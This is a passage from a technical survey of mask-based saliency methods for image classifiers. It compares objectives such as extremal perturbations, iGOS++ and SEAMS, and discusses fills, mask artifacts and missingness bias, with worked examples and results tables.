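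The smoothness term adds to the problem, since a mask that keeps everything has no edges. In a mask of 224 × 224 pixels, a sharp-edged square covering a tenth of the image has a total variation of about 284, or 2,840 after weighting. Averaging the differences over all the pixels instead of summing them still gives a penalty of about 0.06, far more than the square's smaller area takes off the objective. Taken literally, these weights favour keeping the whole image. The masks in the paper are compact, so the weights that produced them were probably on a different scale.

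### Searching one image at a time

One can minimise the loss separately for each image. Fong and Vedaldi did this with the deletion objective, the area and the smoothness, but without the sufficiency objective. If M marks the region to delete, they minimise

λ₁ × (sum of M) + λ₂ × (sum of cubed differences between neighbours) + f_c(masked-out image)

where the last term is an average over small random shifts of the mask. For the classifier GoogLeNet, the search goes like this:

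1. Start with a 28 × 28 mask that marks a circle in the centre. The circle is the smallest one that achieves 99% of the drop in probability that would come from blurring the whole image.
2. Enlarge the mask by a factor of 8 to 224 × 224 pixels and smooth it.
3. Shift the mask by up to 3 pixels, blur the image where the mask marks it, and run the classifier.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss and adjust the mask with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each value, at a learning rate of 0.1.
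5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 300 iterations.

The coarse mask and the random shifts both make artifacts less likely. The area weight is 10⁻⁴ and the smoothness weight is 10⁻². Since the area term sums 784 mask values, blurring the entire image adds only 0.078 to the objective, while the class probability can add up to 1. The objective therefore gives much more weight to destroying the prediction than to keeping the region small.

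Fong and Vedaldi drew boxes around the regions that various saliency methods marked and blurred the contents. On average, their masks gave the smallest boxes that suppressed the prediction by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. The loss rewards roughly this, so the result mainly confirms that the optimisation works. Some individual masks were more informative. In a picture of chocolate sauce, the mask covered the spoon and not the jar full of sauce, and blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon affected the classifier's prediction more. Fong and Vedaldi looked through the training images for this class, which did seem to contain more spoons than jars.

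Fong and Vedaldi also used the masks to test a hypothesis about a group of classes. In 3,558 photographs of animals from 76 classes, they compared the mask values around the eyes with those around the feet. In every class, the masks on average deleted the eyes more strongly than the feet, though the difference was large for tigers and slight for bison.

Dabkowski and Gal object that such a search is slow and overfits the mask to the image. The smoothness penalty then has to be large to prevent artifacts, which blurs the mask. They instead train a masking network to produce masks in one pass.

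### Fixing the area

A more basic difficulty is that probability, area and smoothness have no common unit, so there is no natural way to choose their weights. In the two-seal example, lowering the deletion weight from 5 to 0.4 makes A the winner, with 0.65 against 0.68, although the photograph and the classifier are unchanged. A difference in size between two masks may therefore come from the evidence or from the weights. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) removes area from the trade-off by fixing it at a fraction a of the image and finding the mask of that area with the highest class score on the masked-in image. It repeats the search for other areas and chooses the smallest one at which the score reaches a threshold. The resulting mask is called an extremal perturbation.

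To enforce the area, Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a target list in which the first fraction 1 − a of the values are zeros and the rest are ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Counting the pixels that are on would not work, because the optimiser adjusts mask values continuously.

Suppose a mask has four values, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the target area is one half. The sorted list is 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, the ideal list is 0, 0, 1, 1, and the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. Gradient descent on this penalty pushes the two highest values towards 1 and the others towards 0. A mask with 0.5 everywhere has the right average but a penalty of 1, so the optimiser cannot meet the target by partially keeping every pixel. The penalty's weight starts at 300 and doubles twice during the search.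 It only has to be large enough to enforce the area, and beyond that its value has little effect on the mask.

Smoothness is also no longer a term in the loss. Fong and colleagues instead give each pixel the highest value among its neighbours, after scaling each neighbour's value down according to its distance. This keeps the peaks at 1 and the edges no steeper than the scaling function. Ordinary blurring would lower the peaks, so a small region could never reach 1. In practice they use a softened maximum, which passes gradients to more than one neighbour.

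The search ran 1,600 steps of gradient descent at each of six mask areas from 5% to 80% of the image, with a blurred fill and the full image's score as the threshold. In principle, no mask smaller than an extremal perturbation reaches the threshold. This holds only among sufficiently smooth masks, and only if the optimiser has found the best one at each size. The sweep is also coarse, so an answer of 20% means that the search succeeded at 20% and failed at 10%.

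For one photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image, and removing the best 20% lowered the score about as far as blurring everything. One modest-sized region therefore came close to passing both tests, even though the search optimised only for sufficiency. With the two seals, however, the same search would stop at A, which fails the removal test. Fong and colleagues also describe a hybrid objective that maximises the score on the masked-in image minus the score on the masked-out image. Both terms are class scores, so no weight is needed to make them comparable. Using probabilities for the two seals, A gets 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 at an area of 10%, while A with B gets 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 at 25%.

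Fong and colleagues compared their maps with others using the pointing game, in which a method scores a hit if the highest point of its map for a class lies on an object of that class. Extremal masks are nearly binary and have no single highest point, so the researchers added up masks of four sizes and smoothed the sum. The table gives the percentage of hits on two collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO, for the classifiers VGG16 and ResNet-50. Contrastive excitation backprop passes a class signal backwards through the network.

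| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Extremal perturbations rank first in only one column. But the game measures agreement with the objects people labelled, so a mask over the spoon in the chocolate sauce picture would count as a miss even if the classifier did rely on the spoon.

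Fong and colleagues also checked whether the best mask of a larger area always scores at least as high as the best mask of a smaller one, up to the area that reaches the threshold. This was true for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images, and they conclude that the network mostly accumulates evidence monotonically. The result is weak support for the monotonicity that makes every destroying region overlap every sufficient one, because that monotonicity concerns all regions and the check covers only the best region of each size. An image that reached the threshold at 5% or 10% also passed automatically, since there were no two smaller areas to compare. Finally, the check uses the raw class score, so it misses cases in which uncovering a ball lowers the probability of "seal" by raising the score of another class.

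### Following the gradient along a path

Even with a fixed area, the gradient can lead the optimiser to a poor mask. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) addresses this with I-GOS, a method that replaces the gradient at the current masked image with one accumulated along a straight line towards a baseline, such as a grey or heavily blurred image, on which the classifier has very low confidence. The idea is that this direction is more likely to lead to the best mask overall, while the ordinary gradient tends to lead to one that is only better than its neighbours.

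This can help when the evidence is redundant. The toy classifier's score for "seal" stops rising once the brightness of the two top pixels adds up to 1. In the intact image the gradient is zero, so an optimiser that started there would get no direction from the class score. As the image fades towards the dark grey fill of 0.2, the sum drops below 1 once the two pixels are more than five eighths of the way there, and the gradient becomes positive for both. An average along the path therefore picks up both pixels. Each step requires many gradient computations, so I-GOS uses a line search to get as much progress as possible from each computation.

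I-GOS optimises only deletion. *iGOS++* (Khorram, Lawson and Li, 2020) adds the sufficiency objective. It optimises one mask for deletion and another for sufficiency, then multiplies them to get the final mask. A pixel gets a high value in the final mask only if both masks give it one. The penalties on size and roughness apply to this final mask. The smoothness penalty also depends on the image, and it discourages changes in the mask where the image is not changing. A mask can therefore follow the edge of an object with little penalty, while a pattern drawn across a clear sky is penalised heavily.

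Adding the second objective improved the insertion score, which measures how quickly the class probability rises as pixels appear in order of saliency. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports a rise from 66% to 73% with masks of 7 × 7, and from 59% to 72% with masks of 28 × 28 and 224 × 224. Some improvement was expected because iGOS++ directly optimises the probability on a masked-in image, but the extra detail was also useful in practice. A network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19 sometimes responded to characters printed on the image. The iGOS++ maps highlighted the characters, while the coarse Grad-CAM maps highlighted only the chest area.

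The path has its own drawback. According to XAITK's *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, a page in a software toolkit's documentation, both methods work poorly when the classifier has very low confidence or makes a wrong prediction. If the probability is low to begin with, it has little room to fall on the way to the baseline. The poor performance on wrong predictions is unfortunate because they are often the ones that most need explaining.

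### Masks of every size at once

Extremal perturbations require a separate search for each area, and the 10% mask is not guaranteed to lie inside the 20% mask. In *Saliency as a Schedule*, Singh and Namboodiri (2024) optimise a single map that ranks all the pixels, and derive 20 masks from it. They make each mask by subtracting a threshold from the map and applying a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A numerical solver sets the thresholds so that the mask areas increase in equal steps. Lowering the threshold raises every mask value, so each mask contains all the smaller ones.

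The loss is the sum of the class scores on the 20 masked-out images minus the sum on the 20 masked-in images. It has no area term because the sum already includes masks of every area used. An important pixel belongs in the smallest masks, because it then appears in almost every masked-in image and can raise the score there. If an image contains two seals, the map should rank both above the background. The class score on the masked-out images falls only once both seals are removed, so ranking the second seal right after the first lowers the loss.

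Nesting the masks assumes that if a region matters alone, it also matters alongside other regions. Singh and Namboodiri make this assumption deliberately, but it can fail in images with competing objects.

Singh and Namboodiri tested their method on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects with two classifiers. It beat Grad-CAM and three gradient methods in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the other three all involved the digits. With the classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.526, against 0.391 for the next best method. The method optimises something close to these two scores, although the test filled in removed pixels differently. They compared their maps with those from iGOS++ and extremal perturbations only by eye, so it is unclear from these results whether ranking all the pixels works better than optimising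 a single mask.

They also replaced the class score with the distance between a layer's activations for the masked-in image and for the full image. The mask then shows which parts of the image the layer responds to. In an image of a dog and a cat, the first of VGG16's three final layers responded to both animals. The cat's influence weakened in the later layers, and the map for the class "dog" covered mostly the dog.

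### SEAMS

This choice of target is central to SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026). SEAMS looks for a small mask that preserves a chosen output g of the network, and it has no deletion objective. The output can be the probability of a class, the final state of a vision transformer's classification token, or the vectors for all the patches.

SEAMS controls the mask's size with a budget α between 0 and 1, which the optimiser adjusts along with the mask. Each pixel has a number that may take any value, and the method turns these numbers into a mask in three steps:

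1. Make every number positive with a smooth function, giving u.
2. Divide u by its average over the image and multiply by α, so that the new average is α.
3. Cut off anything above 1.

Suppose four pixels have u = 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.6, with α = 0.5. The average of u is 1, so step 2 gives 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 1.8, and step 3 reduces the last value to 1. Raising u for one pixel raises the average, which lowers the mask everywhere else. As a result, most values end up near 0 or 1, without the sorting that extremal perturbations need.

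The fill has two ingredients, both made from the image itself. One is a heavily blurred copy, and the other is a distractor, a copy that has been rotated, warped, recoloured and partly covered at random. Where the mask is 0, the fill is α parts distractor and 1 − α parts blur. The loss is

average of ‖g(altered composite) − g(original image)‖² + 2α

where the composite is the image with this fill, and the alterations are random crops, rotations and changes of colour. They are there to prevent the mask from depending on exact pixel positions. The search starts with α = 0.25 and runs Adam for 2,000 steps, with four new distractors at each step.

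For a class probability, the squared difference can never exceed 1, while the penalty for a budget above one half is more than 1. The objective therefore never favours a mask that keeps more than half of the image. If the classifier gives the full image a probability of only 0.6, the limit falls to 18%, because losing the prediction entirely adds only 0.36 to the objective. The fixed weight of 2 makes the same kind of trade-off that Fong and colleagues wanted to avoid. In the two-seal photograph, the objective is 0.20 for A and 0.50 for A with B, so SEAMS keeps A. Trędowicz and colleagues observe this behaviour in photographs of strawberries and of rows of monitors, where the mask keeps one or a few of the objects, and regard it as a direct consequence of asking for sufficiency.

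The mask depends on the target. For one photograph of a sundae, a small vision transformer assigned a probability of 0.47 to "ice cream" and 0.44 to "chocolate sauce". The mask for "ice cream" had a budget of 1.6% and covered part of the white scoop, while the mask for "chocolate sauce" had a budget of 1.4% and covered the brown drizzle. A mask that preserved the classification token needed a budget of 10.5% and covered both.

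#### How well the masks preserve a prediction

The main tests use ROAD, a protocol that replaces each removed pixel with a slightly noisy average of its neighbours. The table shows results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The first two rows show the average class probability, in per cent, when only the highest-ranked pixels remain. The other two show the probability averaged over many stages of removal.

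| Test | SEAMS | iGOS++ | Extremal perturbations | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 10% (higher is better) | 74.2 | 42.8 | 23.7 | 56.4 (DAVE) |
| Keep the top 20% (higher is better) | 80.2 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 75.3 (Integrated Gradients) |
| Remove the least important pixels first (higher is better) | 80.2 | 76.2 | 70.4 | 83.1 (Integrated Gradients) |
| Remove the most important pixels first (lower is better) | 39.7 | 27.4 | 44.4 | 23.2 (LeGrad and C-LRP) |

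With a tenth of the pixels, SEAMS is almost 18 points ahead of DAVE, a recent gradient-based method for vision transformers. On DeiT-III-B/16, a transformer of the same size, it leads by 76.3 to 58.9. But when the most important pixels are removed first, SEAMS comes fourth on ViT-B/16 and third on DeiT-III-B/16. That fits the two-seal example, where a mask over one seal leaves the other in place. iGOS++, which also optimises deletion, does better than SEAMS on this test on both networks. LeGrad and C-LRP also do well on it without a deletion objective, because they trace the prediction back through the network instead of optimising a mask.

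A control experiment makes the lead on the first test look less impressive. On a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, keeping SEAMS's top 10% of pixels gave a class probability of 58.8%, while keeping a random 10% scattered over the image gave 51.6%. Scattered pixels do well because ROAD can reconstruct much of the picture by interpolating between them, and Trędowicz and colleagues treat the random map as a best case for the fill. Keeping a box in the centre, where interpolation helps little, gave 13.5%. A map can therefore improve its score on this test by spreading out the pixels it keeps, as well as by choosing pixels that carry evidence for the class.

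The fill from the optimisation matters even more. Over ten images, the class probability averaged 0.93 when the area outside the mask was blurred, but 0.68 when it was plain grey. For a photograph of a coucal, a bird in the cuckoo family, it was 1.00 with blur and 0.26 with grey, so the pixels inside the mask were sufficient only together with the blurred surroundings. Trędowicz and colleagues call the grey figures conservative lower bounds and state that a mask is sufficient only together with its fill. As the budget shrinks, the distractor almost disappears from that fill. ViT-S/16 masks for class probabilities ended with an average budget of 0.017, which makes the fill more than 98% blurred photograph.

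#### Different networks, different masks

Trędowicz and colleagues also ran SEAMS on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, and compared its masks with those for ViT-S/16. They measured overlap as the area two masks share divided by their combined area. For class probabilities, the overlap between the two networks averaged 0.13. Repeated searches on the same network from different random starting points gave an overlap of about 0.6, so randomness in the search cannot explain most of the difference between the networks. They conclude that the architectures rely on different evidence.

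A transfer test complicates this conclusion. With the top 10% of pixels from a ViT-S/16 mask, ConvNeXt-Tiny gave the class a probability of 53.6%, compared with 58.8% from ViT-S/16 itself. With random pixels, ConvNeXt-Tiny gave 43.9%. With the top 10% from a ConvNeXt-Tiny mask, ViT-S/16 gave 60.3% and ConvNeXt-Tiny gave 67.7%. Each network can apparently use much of the evidence that the search selected for the other. If an image has several sufficient regions, two networks could respond to all of them and still have different smallest ones. Low overlap therefore shows that the smallest regions differ, but it doesn't show that the networks use different evidence.

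The masks depend on what a network has learned. After Trędowicz and colleagues replaced all the weights with random ones, the new masks had an overlap of only 0.04 with the old ones. They also attacked the classifier by slightly changing only the 5% of pixels that a method ranked highest. For ViT-B/16, the attack succeeded on 85% of images with the pixels from SEAMS, and on 90% to 99% with those from each of five gradient-based methods. This supports the distinction between pixels that are sufficient for a prediction and pixels that the prediction is sensitive to.

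#### Cost

The full 2,000 steps take about 40 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. For the comparison with other methods, Trędowicz and colleagues ran 500 steps three times and took the median of the three masks. This required 6,000 passes through the network and took 49 seconds. Extremal perturbations took 40 seconds, iGOS++ took 22, and DAVE took about 1.

A shorter search can score higher. On 100 images, 50 steps took 5 seconds and gave a class probability of 79.6% with the top 10% of pixels, while 500 steps gave 73.1%. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels. A mask that has shrunk to 2% of the image contains little information about how to choose the rest of the top 10%. The best-scoring mask in this test is therefore not the one closest to the smallest sufficient region.

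### Segmentation

The same objectives work for networks that label every pixel instead of the whole image. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe Is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation*, start with the region that the network has labelled as, say, a train. They expand it until the network, given only that region, outlines nearly the same train, with an overlap score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Then they prune the region by gradient descent on area, smoothness and the loss of overlap, with no deletion term. In everyday photographs, the pruned regions had about a fifth as many pixels as the objects and often followed the objects' outlines. In abdominal CT scans, they had more than 11 times as many pixels as the organs, possibly because organs resemble the surrounding tissue and the network needs the context. The average overlap after pruning was about 0.8 in both cases,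 so many of the pruned regions no longer met the first stage's 0.9 threshold for sufficiency.

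## How to remove part of an image without adding new evidence

The fill that replaces removed pixels is part of the classifier's input, so it can add evidence as well as hide it. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a region painted green. The classifier may treat the green as grass, which raises the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". They call this introduced evidence. It can make a region seem sufficient because the fill around it supports the class, or make removing a region seem to destroy the prediction because the fill supports a different class.

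### What each fill leaves and what it adds

The simplest fill is a constant colour, usually black or the average colour of the training images. It erases everything in the region that was not already that colour, but adds a flat shape with hard edges. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. When half of each photograph was blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". They call this kind of distortion missingness bias, and found similar results when they filled the squares with the dataset's average colour or a random colour for each image.

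Noise gives every pixel its own random value. This avoids flat areas but adds a fine-grained texture that photographs rarely contain. In the same experiments, noise distorted the predictions about as much as black did.

Blur takes the fill from the image itself, so the colours match the surroundings and there are few hard edges. Its weakness is what it leaves behind. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and the width σ sets how far the average reaches. Dabkowski and Gal use a σ of 10 pixels, as do Fong and Vedaldi at full strength. If a pattern of stripes repeats every P pixels, the blur multiplies its contrast by exp(−2π²σ²/P²):

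| Stripes repeat every | Contrast that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 pixels | less than 0.001% |
| 20 pixels | 0.7% |
| 50 pixels | 45% |
| 100 pixels | 82% |
| 200 pixels | 95% |

Blur removes fine detail such as a seal's whiskers, but it hardly changes the broad bands of sky, water and sand at a seashore. Dabkowski and Gal name seashores and mountains as cases in which blur fails to remove the evidence. Jain and colleagues blurred whole ImageNet photographs and could still roughly make out the labels by eye. Blur caused less missingness bias than a constant colour, but some of that advantage presumably came from evidence that blur left in the image.

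Dabkowski and Gal's other fill is a random colour with noise added. Each filled image has the faults of both a constant colour and noise, but the fill can change every time the classifier runs, which makes it harder to learn a mask that exploits the fill.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) compared 11 fills by how far the class scores fell as the fill replaced the image, and by how far the edited image lay from the nearest training image in the classifier's activations. Among the existing fills, those that removed more evidence also produced images farther from the training images. For most of the fills, the classifier still predicted some class confidently when the image contained only fill, so a patch that looks blank to a person can carry evidence for a classifier.

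One solution computes a separate fill for each network. It fixes the strength of every spatial frequency at its average in the dataset, then adjusts the phases to bring the activations that enter the last layer as close to zero as possible. If these activations were zero, the class scores would equal the last layer's constant terms. This fill gave a better balance between the two measures. However, the activations are near zero only when the fill covers the whole image, and the same pixels may have a different effect beside part of a real photograph.

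### Mask artifacts

A mask can add evidence of its own. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph that a classifier confidently labels "tabby cat" until they apply a mask that changes the image almost imperceptibly.

Tiny changes to the mask at many pixels can add up to a large drop in the class probability. Suppose the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values, where each pixel has its own weight w, brightness x and fill a. Lowering a pixel's mask value by d changes the score by −d × w × (x − a). Now suppose that w × (x − a) is 0.01 for about half of the 50,176 pixels and −0.01 for the rest. Lowering the mask from 1 to 0.98 at every pixel in the first half reduces the score by 25,088 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 5. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a probability of 0.95 falls to 0.11, although no pixel has moved more than 2% of the way to its fill.

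Gradient descent readily finds masks that change a classifier's prediction by adding new patterns to the image. Fong and Vedaldi show one mask that formed swirls along the rim of a cup and another that put sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole. Constant and noise fills produced these artifacts more easily than blur did, because such fills allow sharp contrasts.

Vision transformers have the same weakness. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports a test with an all-black image, which contains no evidence for any class. Saliency maps optimised without constraints, with a separate value for each colour channel, made ResNet-50 predict the target class in 97.1% of cases and DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, in 99.5%. The maps must have supplied the evidence. With one of the paper's proposed constraints, the rate was 0.1% for both networks.

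### Defences against artifacts

The total variation (TV) penalty discourages speckled masks. But it penalizes faint patterns only lightly, because Dabkowski and Gal square the differences between neighbouring values. A step of 0.02 adds 1/2,500 as much to the penalty as a step from 0 to 1. If the speckles in the example are randomly placed, their total variation is about 20, compared with 284 for the sharp-edged square in the previous section. A penalty strong enough to rule out faint artifacts therefore penalizes the crisp edges of a good mask much more. Fong and Vedaldi cube the differences, which reduces the penalty on faint patterns even further.

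A low-resolution mask addresses the problem more directly. Each value in Fong and Vedaldi's 28 × 28 mask controls a block of roughly 8 × 8 pixels, so the optimiser cannot change pixels individually. If the positive and negative pixels are mixed at random, their effects largely cancel within each block. The same 2% change then lowers the score by about 0.5 instead of 5, and the probability falls only to 0.92. However, the mask cannot follow thin structures.

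Fong and Vedaldi also shift the mask by small random amounts. A speckle pattern that matches the pixels in one position lines up with unrelated pixels after a shift, so its effect there averages out to about zero. To lower the loss, the optimiser has to find a mask that works in many positions.

As a final defence, Dabkowski and Gal draw a new fill every time they edit an image. Half of the time the fill is the blurred photograph, and otherwise it is a random colour with Gaussian noise. For a pixel with a brightness of 0.5, lowering the mask darkens the pixel if the fill is 0.2 and brightens it if the fill is 0.8. A mask chosen before the fill is drawn cannot rely on the pixel getting darker or brighter. They report that this greatly improved the masks from their masking network. SEAMS similarly draws new distractors at every step.

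### Filling the gap with generated content

These defences make a mask harder to exploit, but the edited images still don't look like photographs. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, propose filling the removed region with content that could plausibly have been there. In principle, the probability of a class given only the visible pixels is an average of its probability over everything the hidden pixels might contain, weighted by how likely each possibility is. They approximate this average with samples from a generative model trained to complete images.

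Such a model has to know which pixels to keep and which to replace, so a mask value of 0.5 makes no sense. Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, therefore learns a probability of keeping or dropping each pixel:

1. Start with every probability at 0.5.
2. Draw several masks of zeros and ones from these probabilities.
3. Have the generative model fill in the dropped pixels of each image.
4. Run the classifier and adjust the probabilities by gradient descent. Because a strict choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, use a smooth approximation of it.
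5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 batches, which takes about a minute per image.

They test two objectives, both based on the log-odds s = log p − log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class. To find the smallest destroying region, they minimise

s(masked-out image) + λ × (number of pixels removed)

and to find the smallest sufficient region, they minimise

−s(masked-in image) + λ × (number of pixels kept)

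The deletion objective produced more artifacts, especially when the removed region was filled with the average colour. Chang and colleagues suspect that this objective is too easy to satisfy, because evidence for any of the other 999 classes lowers the probability of the chosen one. An artifact has to support the chosen class to satisfy the sufficiency objective. They used the sufficiency objective for the remaining experiments.

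The table compares fills on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with ResNet as the classifier. The saliency metric is the log of the crop's share of the image minus the log of the class probability on the crop. The localisation error is the percentage of images in which a box around the mask does not match a hand-drawn box around the object. Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
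|---|---|---|
| FIDO, average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| FIDO, blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| FIDO, random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| FIDO, average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| FIDO, variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| FIDO, CA-GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masking network | 0.076 | 47.8% |

Masks made with CA-GAN, the stronger of the two generative models, scored best on the saliency metric. The metric uses a crop with no fill, so it does not favour them. They also had the worst localisation error in the table, which Chang and colleagues attribute to their compactness, since people tend to draw boxes around whole objects. Dabkowski and Gal's network came second on the saliency metric without any generated content, so masks can be compact without a realistic fill.

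Filling the removed region with a generative model such as CA-GAN is not enough by itself. When Chang and colleagues added CA-GAN to Fong and Vedaldi's search, they had to threshold the continuous mask, and the results depended heavily on the threshold they chose. On 1,000 images, the best threshold gave a saliency metric of 0.535, compared with −0.092 for FIDO (lower is better). FIDO still used a 56 × 56 mask and a small TV penalty, because some artifacts appeared outside the objects even with CA-GAN.

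In one photograph of a goose, the FIDO mask with generated surroundings kept the class probability at 0.999. Hiding the head as well lowered it only to 0.945, but hiding the body instead lowered it to 0.347, so the body mattered more, at least in this picture.

### When the generative model puts the evidence back

Picard and colleagues object that generated content may restore what the mask removed. Suppose a classifier identifies huskies by the snow behind them. If the mask removes the snow, the generative model will probably generate more snow, because snow fits the rest of the scene. If the mask removes the dog, the model fills that space with snow too, which increases the evidence for "husky". The removal test would then fail to reveal that the classifier relies on snow.

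The objection applies to sufficiency as well. Given only a beak and an eye, a good enough generative model may fill in the rest of the goose, and the classifier may then recognise the generated part. Chang and colleagues expect their method to improve as generative models do, since it is limited by the models' accuracy, but a better model is also better at reconstructing the object from a fragment.

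The right way to fill a removed region depends on the question. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the likely contents of the hidden pixels, given the visible ones, is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the rules of probability. On this view, repainting the snow is correct because the rest of the photograph already implied it. Likewise, the generative model in the earlier smile detector example kept restoring the smiling mouth. A generated fill tests whether a region holds information that the rest of the image lacks. Testing whether the classifier responds to the snow itself requires a fill without snow, even if the result looks unnatural.

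### Classifiers that never trained on masked images

A common objection to all artificial fills is that a classifier's output on such unfamiliar images is unreliable, since a drop in probability might come from the lost evidence or just from the strangeness of the image. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that this version of the objection is too weak because, for a given trained model, replacing the features is unambiguously what changed the prediction.

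Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. When an input is unlike any in the training data, however, the output depends partly on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights. They give the example of a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with a special mask token. That token never occurred in the training data, so the explanation compares the original prediction with an output the model did not learn from data.

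The remedy is to train the classifier on masked inputs too. In text experiments, Hase and colleagues added to the training data a copy of each example with only 5% to 50% of its tokens left. Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, while accuracy on text with tokens removed rose by up to 22.9 points. Small sufficient subsets often became harder to find, which suggests that some of those found for ordinary models were sufficient because the masked inputs were unfamiliar to the models. Realistic replacements did not solve the problem in their tests. Averaging over replacement words proposed by a language model often lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best removal method did.

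Jain and colleagues found a similar benefit for images. ResNet-50 often changed its prediction even when they blacked out the least salient squares first, but a version trained with half the squares missing was much more stable. However, retraining produces a different classifier, and masks learned for it may not explain the original classifier.

Jain and colleagues also tested learned masks directly. They ran Fong and Vedaldi's search on ResNet-50 with a black fill and a 14 × 14 mask, then blacked out the highest-ranked squares. The prediction changed about as quickly as it did when they blacked out random squares. The masks may have been uninformative, but missingness bias from the black squares could also have hidden a real difference. Jain and colleagues did not try blur, Fong and Vedaldi's usual fill, in this experiment.

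### Dropping tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer doesn't need a fill, because its self-attention layers accept any number of tokens, the vectors that represent the patches. Jain and colleagues drop the removed region's tokens before the first layer, and the remaining tokens keep their position information. With this method, a small transformer, ViT-S, kept a nearly even spread of predicted classes after losing half of each image. When its prediction changed, the new label was usually related to the old one. Part of the improvement came from the architecture, since the transformer was also much less biased than ResNet-50 when both received black squares. Dropping tokens reduced the bias further.

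Later results cast doubt on the claim in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) tested ViT-B/16 on brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue images. They measured bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted class frequencies on masked and on complete images, which is 0 if the frequencies are the same. On one of the three collections, the bias was 0.170 with black patches, 0.097 with the average colour and 0.150 when they blocked all attention to the removed patches. Blocking attention in every layer has the same effect on the remaining tokens as discarding the removed ones. For a classifier with two equally common classes, 0.150 would mean a shift from an even split to about 77% against 23%.

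Some of this shift could be legitimate, because a scan should look healthier once its tumour is gone. But Sridhar and colleagues found that predictions on brain scans skewed towards "healthy" even when they left the central patches, where tumours are most likely, uncovered. Their remedy, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and corrects its class scores z to Wz + b, with W and b chosen so that the corrected prediction on a masked image matches the original prediction on the complete one. This reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.0088. However, this is a problem for a deletion test, because W and b are fitted to recover the original label even when the mask has removed all the evidence for it. Sridhar and colleagues also warn of overfitting when there are many classes, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W and b would contain about a million numbers.

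*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) presents evidence that information about the object spreads into the tokens for background patches. Removing the object's tokens before the first layer prevents this, but removing them later may leave some of that information in the background tokens. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) removes tokens by setting their columns in the attention matrices to zero. Each row's weights originally add up to 1, so this also weakens the signal from the tokens that remain unless one rescales the remaining weights.

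Researchers have not settled on one method. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) still sets removed patches to zero. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) replaces each patch with its own average colour, which turns the removed region into large coloured squares. In a picture of a dog and a cat, this fill favoured neither class by more than 0.01 in raw score. That result comes from a single image, and the fill would probably leave a seashore recognisable, as blurring does.

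Dropping tokens is hard to combine with learned masks mainly because a token is either present or absent. Jain and colleagues could not use token dropping with Fong and Vedaldi's search, which needs values in between to compute a gradient. Hase and colleagues had already worked around this for text by sampling masks of zeros and ones, blocking attention to the removed tokens, and using a smooth approximation to get gradients, much as FIDO does for pixels. But on all five datasets in their main comparison, this search did worse than trying random subsets with the same amount of computation.

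## Networks that predict masks from several layers of feature maps

Fong and Vedaldi's search takes 300 steps for every photograph. Dabkowski and Gal instead train a masking network that takes an image and a class and outputs a mask in one forward pass. Training minimises their four-term loss over 250,000 ImageNet photographs, so most of the computation happens once, in advance.

Training a network also makes mask artifacts less likely, because the network uses the same weights for every image and cannot store a separate speckle pattern for each one. It could still learn a general way to produce artifacts. Dabkowski and Gal accept that this is possible in theory but say it is hard in practice, because the network's structure makes some patterns more likely than others. Later experiments with a simpler loss did produce a network that had learned to do this.

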